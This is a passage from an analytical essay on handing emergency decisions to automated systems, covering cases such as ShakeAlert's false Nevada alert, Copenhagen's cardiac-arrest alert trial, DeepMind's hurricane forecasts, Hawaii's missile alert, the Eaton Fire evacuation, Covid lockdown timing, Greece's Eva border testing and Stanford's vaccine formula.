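ShakeAlert made a similar mistake on 4 December 2025, when it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. It issued the first message at 8:07:09 a.m. local time, according to the ShakeAlert record. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that phones sounded in the San Francisco Bay Area, around Sacramento and in eastern California.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the false alert to false readings from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border. Three of the readings came from a communications fault between Reno and the centres that process the data. The fourth seismometer had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals weren't good enough to prevent the alert.

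Comparing several stations is normally a strong check, but only if they fail independently. Suppose, using invented odds, that each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at a given moment. The chance of five independent false readings is then one in a quadrillion. In Nevada, the five readings came from only three separate faults, and the chance of three independent faults is one in a billion, which is a million times higher. A system that treats three false readings from one fault as independent will greatly underestimate the chance that all the readings are false.

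USGS is changing how the earthquake-warning software recognises false triggers, but it still requires extremely fast alerts and has not proposed that a person approve each one. That makes sense, because waiting for approval would leave the people who most need a warning without one. A false alert mostly frightens people and takes up a few minutes, though the larger danger is that they will ignore the next alert.

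Human error explains very little of why earthquake warnings are automated. Even the best seismologist could not read five instruments, estimate a magnitude and warn a city within 16 seconds.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A dispatcher has more time than that, but not much. When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls with every minute until somebody starts chest compressions. The dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what may be a confused description, send an ambulance, and tell the caller how to give compressions.

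At Copenhagen's emergency medical service, a machine-learning model analyzed calls and recalculated every second the probability that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. When this passed a preset threshold, the model could put a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher could ignore the alert or follow it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board. In an earlier study of past calls, the model had found more cardiac arrests than dispatchers had.

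Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran a randomised trial from September 2018 to December 2019 to test whether the alerts helped. The model flagged a possible arrest in 5,242 calls, and a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher would see each alert. The researchers then used a national registry to find the calls in which the patient had suffered an arrest, and excluded some cases, such as repeat calls and patients who were already receiving chest compressions. That left 654 calls, 318 with the alert shown and 336 with it hidden.

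| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognise one | About 1.7 minutes | About 1.7 minutes |
| Calls where the dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But the model had flagged all of these arrests, after about 1.4 minutes on average. If dispatchers had followed every alert they saw, they would have caught the 22 arrests they missed and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner.

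Dispatchers probably didn't follow the alerts because most were wrong. Of the 2,581 cardiac arrests the model suspected in the group where dispatchers could see alerts, 2,122 (82%) were false alarms. Across all the calls it processed, the model caught 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers caught 77.5%. But when dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the model. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the tool also didn't explain its predictions, so dispatchers had no reasoning to evaluate. Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have given dispatchers more training. The dispatchers' behavior looks less like algorithm aversion than a reasonable response to a system that often raises false alarms, much like the one at Neiman Marcus.

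Yet dispatchers may still have been wrong not to follow every alert. According to Blomberg and colleagues, doing so in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 more full emergency responses, increasing the number of ambulances sent out with lights and sirens by 2.7%. That is about three extra responses a day in a region of 1.8 million people, and 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Dispatchers should therefore follow the alerts if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending a full response unnecessarily, as many people would say it is. But the trial doesn't show how many of the 54 patients would have survived, or who else might have waited longer for an ambulance.

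A small benefit from the alerts is still quite possible. Dispatchers who couldn't see them recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points even if dispatchers had followed every one, and the researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 10. A standard calculation from the counts puts the effect between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 7.

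Copenhagen's result is some evidence against the idea that human error will drive emergency services to hand decisions to AI. The service had measured that dispatchers were missing cardiac arrests and that a machine could find more of them. Yet dispatchers hardly changed what they did, because the machine still needed their agreement and it raised many more false alarms than they did.

The service could have given the model one more level of authority, so that an ambulance left automatically unless the dispatcher cancelled it. That would have sent help sooner, but someone would still have had to talk the caller through chest compressions. The service would also have needed a more reliable system, because its servers were too small and the model processed only three quarters of the calls during the trial.

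### Google's hurricane model

Hurricane forecasters have days to work and unusually good feedback. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast for each storm every six hours, predicting its position and wind speed up to five days ahead. Within a week it knows how far off each prediction was. In 2025, it issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern Pacific.

Traditional weather models start from current conditions and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move, which takes hours on a supercomputer. AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes. The National Hurricane Center first used them in its real-time work in 2025, including one it developed with Google DeepMind. DeepMind's model runs many times from slightly different starting conditions, and forecasters use the average of the runs and the spread between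 them.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the NHC's own annual assessment, compares the agency's official forecasts with those of the available models on the same cases. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre, in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
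|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's three-day forecasts in the Atlantic had errors 18% smaller than the NHC's. That gap of 15 miles is about three times the amount by which the NHC improved on its own average for the previous five years, so the report understates the lead by calling it slight. The older models did much worse at the same range, with the main American global model out by 128.6 miles and the European one by 102.7. The five-day results are less certain, because they rest on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and the comparison leaves out the first few storms of the season, before DeepMind's model was available.

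The official forecasters could often consult DeepMind's output before they published, yet their storm-track forecasts were usually less accurate than the model's. People who can overrule a formula often make its answers worse. But 2025 was the model's first season, and forecasters had little reason to trust it at the start.

The National Hurricane Center's forecasters did better on wind speed. In the Atlantic, they were about as accurate as DeepMind's model. In the eastern Pacific, they were more accurate at every forecast range, with an average error of 10.5 knots at three days compared with DeepMind's 12.9.

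### Following the model without copying it

Hurricane Melissa, which devastated western Jamaica in October 2025, showed how well the combination could work. A week before landfall, the models' forecasts of the storm's path differed, but DeepMind's correctly predicted its path and extreme strength, according to KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends, the future of forecasting is* (2025). Freedman's *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (2025) reports that about three days before landfall, the model gave forecasters unusually high confidence that Melissa would strengthen rapidly. For the first time, the NHC predicted that a storm that had only just become a hurricane would reach Category 5, the highest category.

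The meteorologist Norcross (2025), in *Reflecting on hurricane season 2025*, claims that the National Hurricane Center was routinely deferring to DeepMind's model by 2025. Its forecasters seem to have given the model a great deal of weight and then improved on it. A preview of the center's annual report found that its forecasts of Hurricane Melissa's strength beat every model at nearly every range, which would have been impossible if forecasters had simply copied one of them.

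DeepMind's model stayed ahead in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives scores up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined, calculated by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days, while the two were about level on wind speed. These results come mostly from the Pacific. The Atlantic had only one hurricane all season, and it struck Florida in October, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026).

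A forecast with a smaller average error isn't always better to act on. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were the most accurate overall, but they swung back and forth from one run to the next, Local 10 reports. The NHC moved its forecast steadily eastward, and Franklin thought the NHC had settled on the right track sooner. The NHC gives up some accuracy to avoid such swings, because a county can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again.

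That is a good reason to smooth the forecast, but a person doesn't necessarily have to do it. A simple formula that averages the last few runs would also make the forecast steadier, though the formula, like a forecaster, might respond too slowly to a real change of course.

Someone also has to test which AI models are accurate, and at what. The European weather centre's AI model forecast storm tracks well in 2025, but its wind-speed forecasts were worse than a simple estimate based on past storms. An emergency office that bought AI forecasting because of the track results might have badly underestimated a storm's strength. In August 2026, the centre introduced a correction that cut the wind-speed errors to a third of their previous size in tests on the 2025 season.

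In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett rejects the idea that AI will replace human forecasters, arguing that experts need to evaluate the tools and present a consistent account of the risk. He also claims that the official forecast is more skilful than any single model, but the NHC's own track scores for 2025 contradict this. His argument about evaluating the tools is stronger, because the NHC learned how far to trust each model only by checking that model's forecasts for months.

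Even if the handover of forecasting to AI went perfectly, state and local officials would still decide whether to evacuate. A better forecast makes their decision easier by shrinking the area at risk. The NHC draws its warning cone to contain two thirds of its recent forecast errors. The 2026 Atlantic cone is 190 miles wide three days ahead. Had the NHC matched DeepMind at that range in 2025, its errors would have been 18% smaller. The same reduction would make the cone about 34 miles narrower at that point. Fewer towns would then have to consider evacuating for a storm that misses them, but officials would still have to decide how much risk justifies an evacuation.

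### Hawaii's false missile alert

Two well-known failures show what institutions do after people get a warning wrong. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state's emergency agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates emergency alerts, found that a supervisor had started a surprise drill during a change of shift by playing a recorded message. The recording included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer, who said he believed the attack was real, chose the live alert and confirmed it when the software asked. Early reports had blamed a careless click on a menu. Nobody else had to approve the alert, and his agency had no correction ready to send.

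This was a wrong prediction followed by a long delay. The agency responded by requiring two people to send an alert, writing a cancellation message in advance and suspending its drills. Congress later gave the federal government primary responsibility for missile alerts, but none of these changes gave a machine more authority.

Requiring a second officer's approval makes false alerts less likely but missed alerts more likely. Suppose each officer has a 1% chance of mistaking a drill for an attack. If their mistakes are independent, requiring two approvals reduces the chance of a false alert to 0.01%. But if each also has a 1% chance of hesitating during a real attack, the chance that the alert fails to go out rises from 1% to about 2%. The officers' mistakes are also hardly independent if both hear the same misleading recording, just as the three seismometers' errors weren't independent when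 they shared a faulty connection.

The state had time for this check because a missile from North Korea would take perhaps 20 minutes to arrive. Waiting another 30 seconds for a colleague's approval would use little of that time, but the same delay would make most earthquake warnings worthless. A fully automatic missile alert would also depend on sensors that have never been tested by a real attack on Hawaii, which is the problem Petrov faced. The cheapest improvement would be to have the software block any live alert until the military confirmed a launch, which would need no AI.

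### The late order in Altadena

The opposite failure happened in Altadena, a community north of Los Angeles. The Eaton Fire started in the hills above it on the evening of 7 January 2025, in winds strong enough to ground firefighting aircraft. Officials ordered people in eastern neighbourhoods to leave that evening, but didn't order West Altadena to evacuate until about 3:25 the next morning, when homes there were already burning. The fire killed 19 people, all but one of them in the west.

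A review published in September 2025, which Los Angeles County commissioned from the consultancy McChrystal Group, described outdated policies, too few staff and confusion over who was responsible for evacuation decisions. It also reported that fire staff in the field had suggested wider evacuations around midnight. If so, a better prediction would not have been enough, because the fire staff had already made roughly the right one and the order still took more than three hours. As in Hawaii, the main remedy was better procedure, with technology in support. The review recommended clearer authority, more staff and training, and better systems for sharing information.

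A model might have helped by detecting the fire's spread sooner, but it would have had little information from the air, on a night when hundreds of people were reporting different things and embers were starting new fires far ahead of the main one. A written rule might have helped more. Fire services sometimes pick a road or ridge in advance and evacuate the next area when the fire reaches it, much as Noorderzijlvest closes its dykes at 3 metres.

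The county could also give such a rule authority at the veto level. When a fire crossed the line, the order would go out in ten minutes unless the commander stopped it. As in the river town, that would mean fewer missed or late orders but more false alarms. Frail people can die in a needless evacuation, and cars leaving a safe area can block the road for people leaving a dangerous one. The county would also have to decide publicly how many needless evacuations it would accept to prevent one late order.

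### What is on sale and what offices use

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the RAND study *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support American emergency management. About half were designed for the field or had a record of use in it. More than 40% were general tools, such as translation services and chatbots, that might be useful in a disaster.

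Very few of these products would take over a decision. Most supply information, such as a risk score, a damage estimate or a draft message, which people must combine with other information. The evacuation products, for example, predict where traffic will jam and how long an area will take to clear. Jensen and colleagues consider this appropriate because they think people should stay in charge of emergency management.

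Far fewer emergency offices have AI than one would expect from the size of the market. In a 2025 survey that the RAND study cites, under a quarter of local emergency offices had access to any AI, compared with 58% of state offices. Only 11% at either level had it in-house, and 37% of local offices had none and could not get any. These figures are more than a year old, so access has probably increased. In a separate survey, 79% of state agencies wanted AI or machine learning that they did not yet use.

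The main obstacles are shortages of money and skilled staff, but the products are also poorly suited to disasters. Most need a continuous internet connection, which a storm or fire can cut. Over two thirds of the companies don't advertise round-the-clock technical support, and one product in five works only with another product. The RAND researchers did not observe which products offices actually use or how well they perform, so a long customer list doesn't show that a tool works in a real emergency. The Copenhagen trial and the NHC's annual scores are much better evidence, and both required an institution to keep careful records of its own mistakes.

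The most common use of AI in emergency management so far is office work. Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, describe workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations, including state and local emergency offices. Many used language models to take notes, translate, summarise information or draft plans and exercises. One state official had cut the time needed to prepare a request for federal disaster aid from several days to hours. Some used personal accounts because their employer had not approved a tool, and they avoided entering anything confidential.

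The participants named 40 promising uses for AI. They most often wanted help with predicting a disaster's effects and making sense of too much information, and some wanted it to detect when conditions had met a trigger for action in an existing plan. None of the 40 uses would let a machine order an evacuation. One city was building dispatch software that would send notifications automatically, but only after a person approved them. Under the report's guiding principles, AI must support human judgement, and officials must stay accountable for any decision based on AI.

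These managers had volunteered for a project set up to encourage AI in emergency management. The Markle Foundation, a charity, funded both the project and RAND's study. The volunteers were probably more enthusiastic about AI than the average emergency manager, which makes their reluctance to give up decisions more convincing. They doubted that current models were accurate enough, and they worried about losing oversight and weakening human judgement. Some also feared that inexperienced staff would miss a model's errors and act on them.

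Few were afraid of losing their jobs, because most offices have hardly any staff to replace. Greenberg and Anderson note that more than half of local emergency agencies have one full-time employee or none. Understaffing could push these offices towards automatic decisions more than any past mistake. A county with only one emergency manager has a strong reason to want evacuation orders that go out automatically while that person is asleep, but it is also the kind of county least able to test such a system before relying on it.

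## Pandemic response: forecasts, testing and lockdowns

A government facing an epidemic usually has days or weeks to make a decision, much longer than a county facing a wildfire. Waiting is still expensive, because infections multiply in the meantime:

growth during a delay = 2^(days of delay ÷ doubling time in days)

During a week's delay, infections multiply by about five (2^(7/3)) if they double every three days, and by about 2.2 if they double every six.

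Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that by mid-March 2020 the authorities had reported only 590 cases and 10 deaths, and that people struggled to grasp how quickly such small numbers would become very large. If cases double every six days, 590 grow to about 6,700 in three weeks, compared with about 75,500 if they double every three days.

The government's scientists assumed the slower rate. The minutes of their main committee, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), gave doubling times of about five or six days, according to the blog julesandjames (2023), a harsh critic of the committee. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, testified that he and other members changed their minds over the weekend of 14 and 15 March. The blog disputes his further claim that SAGE then called for urgent and strict action.

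### Britain's late decisions in 2020

The Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, judged the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late" in its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. The UK government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. It also thought that introducing lighter restrictions sooner might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

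The estimate comes from Knock and colleagues (2021), a team at Imperial College London that included the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson. They built a model that divided England's population by region, age and stage of infection, and fitted it to records of hospital admissions, deaths and tests. They used it to estimate roughly how fast the virus had spread before and after each change in policy, then simulated the epidemic with the restrictions starting a week earlier. Deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier restrictions could plausibly have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. The doubling formula alone gives a larger reduction, of about 80%, because it assumes that nobody changes their behaviour until the government acts.

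In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), Humpherson, the head of Britain's statistics regulator, objected that the Inquiry's executive summary described this estimated reduction in deaths as "established" by modelling. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, whereas the summary mentioned only the lockdown. Connah (2026), the Inquiry's secretary, replied the same day that "established" had been too definitive. He stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, which he said rested on all the evidence rather than on one model.

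Other critics doubt that lockdowns saved many lives. An article in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis that put the average reduction in Covid deaths at just over 3%, and another study that found no fewer excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that the researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact.

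Comparisons between countries have a serious weakness here, because governments tend to impose the strictest rules where the outbreak is worst, which makes the rules look less effective. Imperial's model can instead overstate a policy's effect by including a fall in infections that began because frightened people were already staying at home. No experiment can show which error is larger, but the claim that acting earlier on a fast-growing epidemic prevents many infections is much more reliable than the figure of 23,000.

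The Inquiry's evidence includes examples of most of the six kinds of human failure, and a better forecast would have helped with only some of them.

| Failure | In the UK in 2020 | Would a better forecast have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | In early March, advisers underestimated how fast infections were doubling | Yes, if enough people had been tested to supply the data |
| Delay | Wales received advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions and began its two-week "firebreak" on 23 October | Partly, by starting the argument sooner |
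| Inconsistency between judges | Four governments facing the same virus chose different restrictions, though local conditions explain some of this | Not much |
| Failure to act on known information | England lifted most restrictions on 4 July despite advice that this was high-risk | No |
| Self-interest | Political disputes disrupted decisions in Northern Ireland, though this doesn't prove that ministers put themselves first | No |
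| Disagreement over values | Ministers had to weigh infections against schooling, jobs and liberty | Only where people disagreed about the odds |

Some people had already seen the danger by early March, when the case for better prediction is strongest. Graham Medley, a modeller who sat on SAGE, told the Inquiry it was clear in February that the epidemic would overwhelm the health service, according to the BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. By autumn, the governments had far more data and had been through one wave, yet the Inquiry found that most of them again acted too late. An AI that gave the same warning would probably have changed little.

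### Eva at the Greek border

From August to the start of November 2020, Greece gave a system called Eva the authority to make a smaller decision, choosing which arriving travellers to test for Covid at its airports, ports and land crossings. The country wanted tourists back but had far fewer tests than arrivals. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani et al., 2021) describes how Eva learned by trial and error, using each day's test results to guide the next day's choices.

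Travellers filled in a form before arrival, giving details such as their age, sex and where they had come from. Eva then worked in a daily cycle:

1. It sorted travellers into types, mainly by country, and separated out a region or a demographic group when earlier results suggested that its infection rate was different.
2. It estimated the infection rate of each type from recent tests. If it had only a few results for a type, it relied more on the results for similar travellers, so one positive out of four tests didn't count as a rate of 25%.
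3. It gave each type a score that combined its estimated infection rate with a bonus for uncertainty.
4. It assigned the available tests to the types with the highest scores, within the limits on arrivals and tests at each crossing.
5. The laboratories returned the results within about two days, and Eva updated its estimates.

The uncertainty bonus directs some tests to types of traveller with few results so far. Suppose 20 of 2,000 travellers from one city have tested positive, a rate of 1%, and none of 20 from another city has. A system that always tested the type with the highest known rate would ignore the second city from then on. Yet if 5% of that city's travellers were infected, there would be a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting 20 negative results in a row. Eva would therefore use some tests on the second city, even though they might find nobody infected. After 200 negative results,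 which would be almost impossible at a 5% rate, Eva could use the tests elsewhere.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem because a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", has the same choice between playing the best machine so far and trying the others. Eva's problem was harder than the textbook version because infection rates changed from week to week and Eva had to choose which travellers to test the next day before it had the previous day's results. To avoid sending too many tests to one unfamiliar group before results came back, it treated pending tests as if they had already made its estimate for that group more certain.

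Bastani and colleagues estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many at the peak of the season. Random testing is a weak baseline, since any competent official would test more travellers from countries with far more infections. Rules based on each country's published cases, deaths and share of positive tests, which many governments were using, are a more useful comparison. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infected travellers as those rules would have. The published figures were poor predictors of how many travellers were infected, perhaps because tourists aren't a typical sample of their country and governments counted cases differently.

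These comparisons are with modelled alternatives, because Greece didn't run the other policies alongside Eva. The people who built Eva also evaluated it. But they had a large amount of live data, and the advantage over published figures is plausible because Eva used test results from the travellers themselves.

Eva had authority only over who got a test. It also estimated infection rates by country, which Greek officials used to decide which countries' travellers needed a negative test before departure. Eva could correct its testing choices the next day, while the entry rules, on which it only advised, could damage a country's tourist trade. Greece used Eva because tests and information were scarce. Officials had made mistakes in choosing whom to test because their usual figures were misleading, but Greece did not need a scandal over those mistakes to justify the system.

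### Google Flu Trends and the Forecast Hub

Eva's tests measured infection directly, whereas most attempts to predict epidemics have relied on less direct signs. The best-known failure is Google Flu Trends, which began estimating flu activity in the United States in 2008 from what people typed into Google's search engine. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived one to two weeks late, while Google could count searches almost at once.

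Google's engineers built Google Flu Trends by comparing 50 million common search terms with past flu figures and keeping the 45 that matched best. With so many terms and so few flu seasons, some would match by chance or because searches for them also rose every winter. The system largely missed the first wave of swine flu, which spread in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that the system's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, and Google had also changed its search engine in ways that encouraged such searches. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

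Researchers still use search data, but now generally as an addition to official data. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025), for instance, uses cleaned-up search data to help predict flu admissions a week ahead. In *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (2026), Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues combine search data with official records to predict when several respiratory diseases will break out.

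During Covid, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub gave forecasters a better way to check their work by collecting predictions from dozens of teams every week, before anyone knew the outcomes. It also combined the predictions into an ensemble. Cramer and colleagues (2022) found that, for forecasts of deaths, about two thirds of the individual models beat a naive baseline, which roughly assumed that next week would be like this week. The ensemble was among the most accurate and the most consistent. Errors grew for dates further ahead, and at 20 weeks they were three to five times as large as at one week.

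Deaths are relatively easy to forecast over a few weeks, because the people who will die have usually already caught the virus. Cases come with less warning. Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead and found that they performed worst when infections were changing quickly. The forecasters gave ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time. As cases climbed in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, when a minister deciding whether to lock down would most need a forecast, the ranges contained the true number less than half the time.

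Medical AI performed even worse during the pandemic. By early 2021, Wynants and colleagues had examined 232 models for diagnosing Covid or predicting how ill a patient would become, in a review they kept updating for the *BMJ*. They recommended none for use in practice and thought only two were promising enough to test further. Roberts and colleagues (2021) looked at systems that read chest X-rays and scans. They selected 62 papers of adequate quality from more than 2,000 and found no model fit for clinical use.

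Many of the faults were basic. Some teams used images of healthy lungs from children and images of Covid from adults, so a model could score well by learning to tell children from adults. Others tested a model on images it had been trained on, because public collections contained duplicates. Teams had built hundreds of systems in a few months because help was urgently needed, but a hospital that trusted their published accuracy could have sent infectious patients home.

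### AI-written forecasts, on past data and live

AI systems can now write forecasting models themselves, and tests of one such system illustrate why it matters whether a test uses past data or live data. Google's researchers, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, built a system in which a language model writes a forecasting program, scores it on past data, and rewrites the more promising versions many times. They tested it on the Hub's task of predicting Covid hospital admissions in American states for the current week and the three that follow. For the 2024–25 season, its forecasts had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the Hub's ensemble. (The score also penalises forecasters for being too sure or too vague, and lower is better.)

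The AI had an unfair advantage because its forecasts started from corrected data. Hospitals report late and revise their figures for weeks. If a state first reported 60 admissions and later corrected this to 100, the Hub's teams had to start from 60, but a system tested a season later would start from 100. Bracher and Funk (2026) reanalysed the results in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* to measure the effect. The AI and the ensemble were level in the fifth of cases where the latest figure was later revised by at most 1%, but the AI's score was 31% better where the revision was a quarter or more. Nine of the 1,430 cases accounted for a fifth of the AI's total advantage. Bracher and Funk concluded that virtually all of the reported gain came from data the Hub's teams couldn't have had.

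Matching the Hub was still impressive, and a revised version of the system then did better in a fair contest. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system submitted live forecasts during the 2025–26 American season, and that an ensemble of its programs matched or beat the Hub ensembles for flu, Covid and RSV, another respiratory virus. Bracher and Funk confirm that it led the rankings for all three diseases, but warn that relative performance can change a great deal over time. This is good evidence that AI can now do much of the forecasters' modelling work. It comes from one fairly ordinary season, so it is much weaker evidence of how well AI would forecast a new virus or a sudden wave.

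That season also surprised human experts. Before it began, the CDC expected the Covid peak to be similar to the previous winter's or higher. Its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* records a peak of 2.0 weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 people, less than half the previous winter's 4.2. RSV peaked about seven weeks later than the year before. The combined peak for Covid, flu and RSV still fell within the CDC's forecast range, because flu made up most of it. The outlook would therefore have worked reasonably well for planning total hospital beds, but not for ordering Covid drugs.

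Agencies still use forecasts as advice. By February 2026, Google's model was one of many contributing to the CDC's live flu forecasts (*Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*, 2026). In *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season*, the agency says the Covid ensemble is meant to help officials anticipate and prepare for surges. Forecasts played a similar role in New Zealand, where Plank, Young and colleagues ran two models on live data every week from May to October 2025 to support winter planning (*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, 2026).

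People also make the final judgement in detecting new outbreaks. The World Health Organization's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system, which more than a hundred countries can access, scans news reports and other public sources for signs of disease. The organisation released a new version with more AI in October 2025. The software sorts and filters reports, and analysts decide which to investigate. The filter therefore has some authority, like the security software that ranks alarms.

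Some newer tools may give earlier warnings, but most of the evidence comes from past data. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an AI agent that chooses among forecasting models and writes reports. In a case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, the agent used 12 weeks of case counts to predict the rise over the next four weeks, before the official outbreak notice. Because researchers chose this single outbreak after it happened, the case study doesn't show how often the agent would have raised false alarms.

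### Testing a policy on an epidemic that is over

Several research teams have moved from predicting epidemics to recommending what to do about them. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) gives each region a language-model adviser, which fits a transmission model to local data, simulates the next few weeks, and exchanges information with the advisers in other regions before recommending restrictions. The researchers tested the system on American data from April to December 2020.

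A bigger problem for such a test than late hospital reports is that the data only record what happened under the restrictions actually in place, so a simulation has to estimate what would have happened under any others. If the simulation assumes that people will obey a third lockdown as well as they obeyed the first, repeated lockdowns will look good. A language model may also have an advantage that no government had in 2020, because its training text probably includes accounts of when the later waves arrived and which measures people came to regret.

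According to *EpiWorld* (2026), policies that reinforcement learning develops in simulated epidemics also transfer poorly to other diseases or periods. In its alternative, a language model proposes measures based on public-health protocols and lessons from past outbreaks, and a second model simulates the consequences. People can read the reasoning and intervene. Researchers also usually test epidemic forecasters as fixed models, although real epidemics produce new variants and the true figures arrive late. The system in *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of its past forecasts and their results, and adjusts as it goes. This is closer to how Eva worked, although Eva could order more tests where data was lacking, while a forecaster has to wait for data from hospitals.

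### Stanford's vaccine formula

Epidemics also force institutions to ration supplies, and a rationing formula can cause trouble even when it predicts nothing. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, a Californian hospital group, used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 vaccine doses. Only seven doses went to its roughly 1,300 residents and fellows, the junior doctors who were treating Covid patients, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). Some senior staff who worked from home got places in the first wave.

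Stanford's vaccine formula used no machine learning, as PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* points out. It gave each employee between 0 and 3.48 points for factors such as age, the prevalence of Covid, and the state's guidelines. Residents lost points because they were young. They also rotated between departments, so they had no assigned location and scored zero for it, according to their email in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020).

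The missing location was a mistake, but the points for age reflected a choice about whom to protect. The California Department of Public Health's *Allocation Guidelines COVID 19 Vaccine Phase 1A* (2020) had two early aims, to keep the health system running and to prevent severe illness in those at highest risk. Keeping the system running favours a 29-year-old who works in intensive care, while preventing severe illness favours a 68-year-old, even one who sees no patients.

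A simplified formula shows the conflict. Suppose the older doctor scores 0.9 for personal risk and 0.1 for exposure at work, while the younger one scores 0.1 and 0.9. If personal risk has a weight of 60% and exposure 40%, the older doctor ranks first by 0.58 to 0.42. If the weights are swapped, the younger doctor ranks first by the same margin. The hospital could not determine which weights to use by collecting more data about the doctors.

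Niraj Sehgal, the hospital's chief medical officer, similarly told The Stanford Daily that any choice of weights would put some group further back. Another hospital leader admitted that they hadn't realised how age would affect the first wave. Most residents would have been among the first 10,000 people vaccinated, but the hospital had only 5,000 doses, which made the ranking indefensible.

The formula didn't prevent human failures either. In a letter quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2020), the residents claimed that leaders knew of the error on Tuesday and decided not to correct it before the list came out on Friday. Sehgal says that people mistook draft lists for final ones. People had chosen every weight in the algorithm, but a manager at the protest told the doctors that it "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

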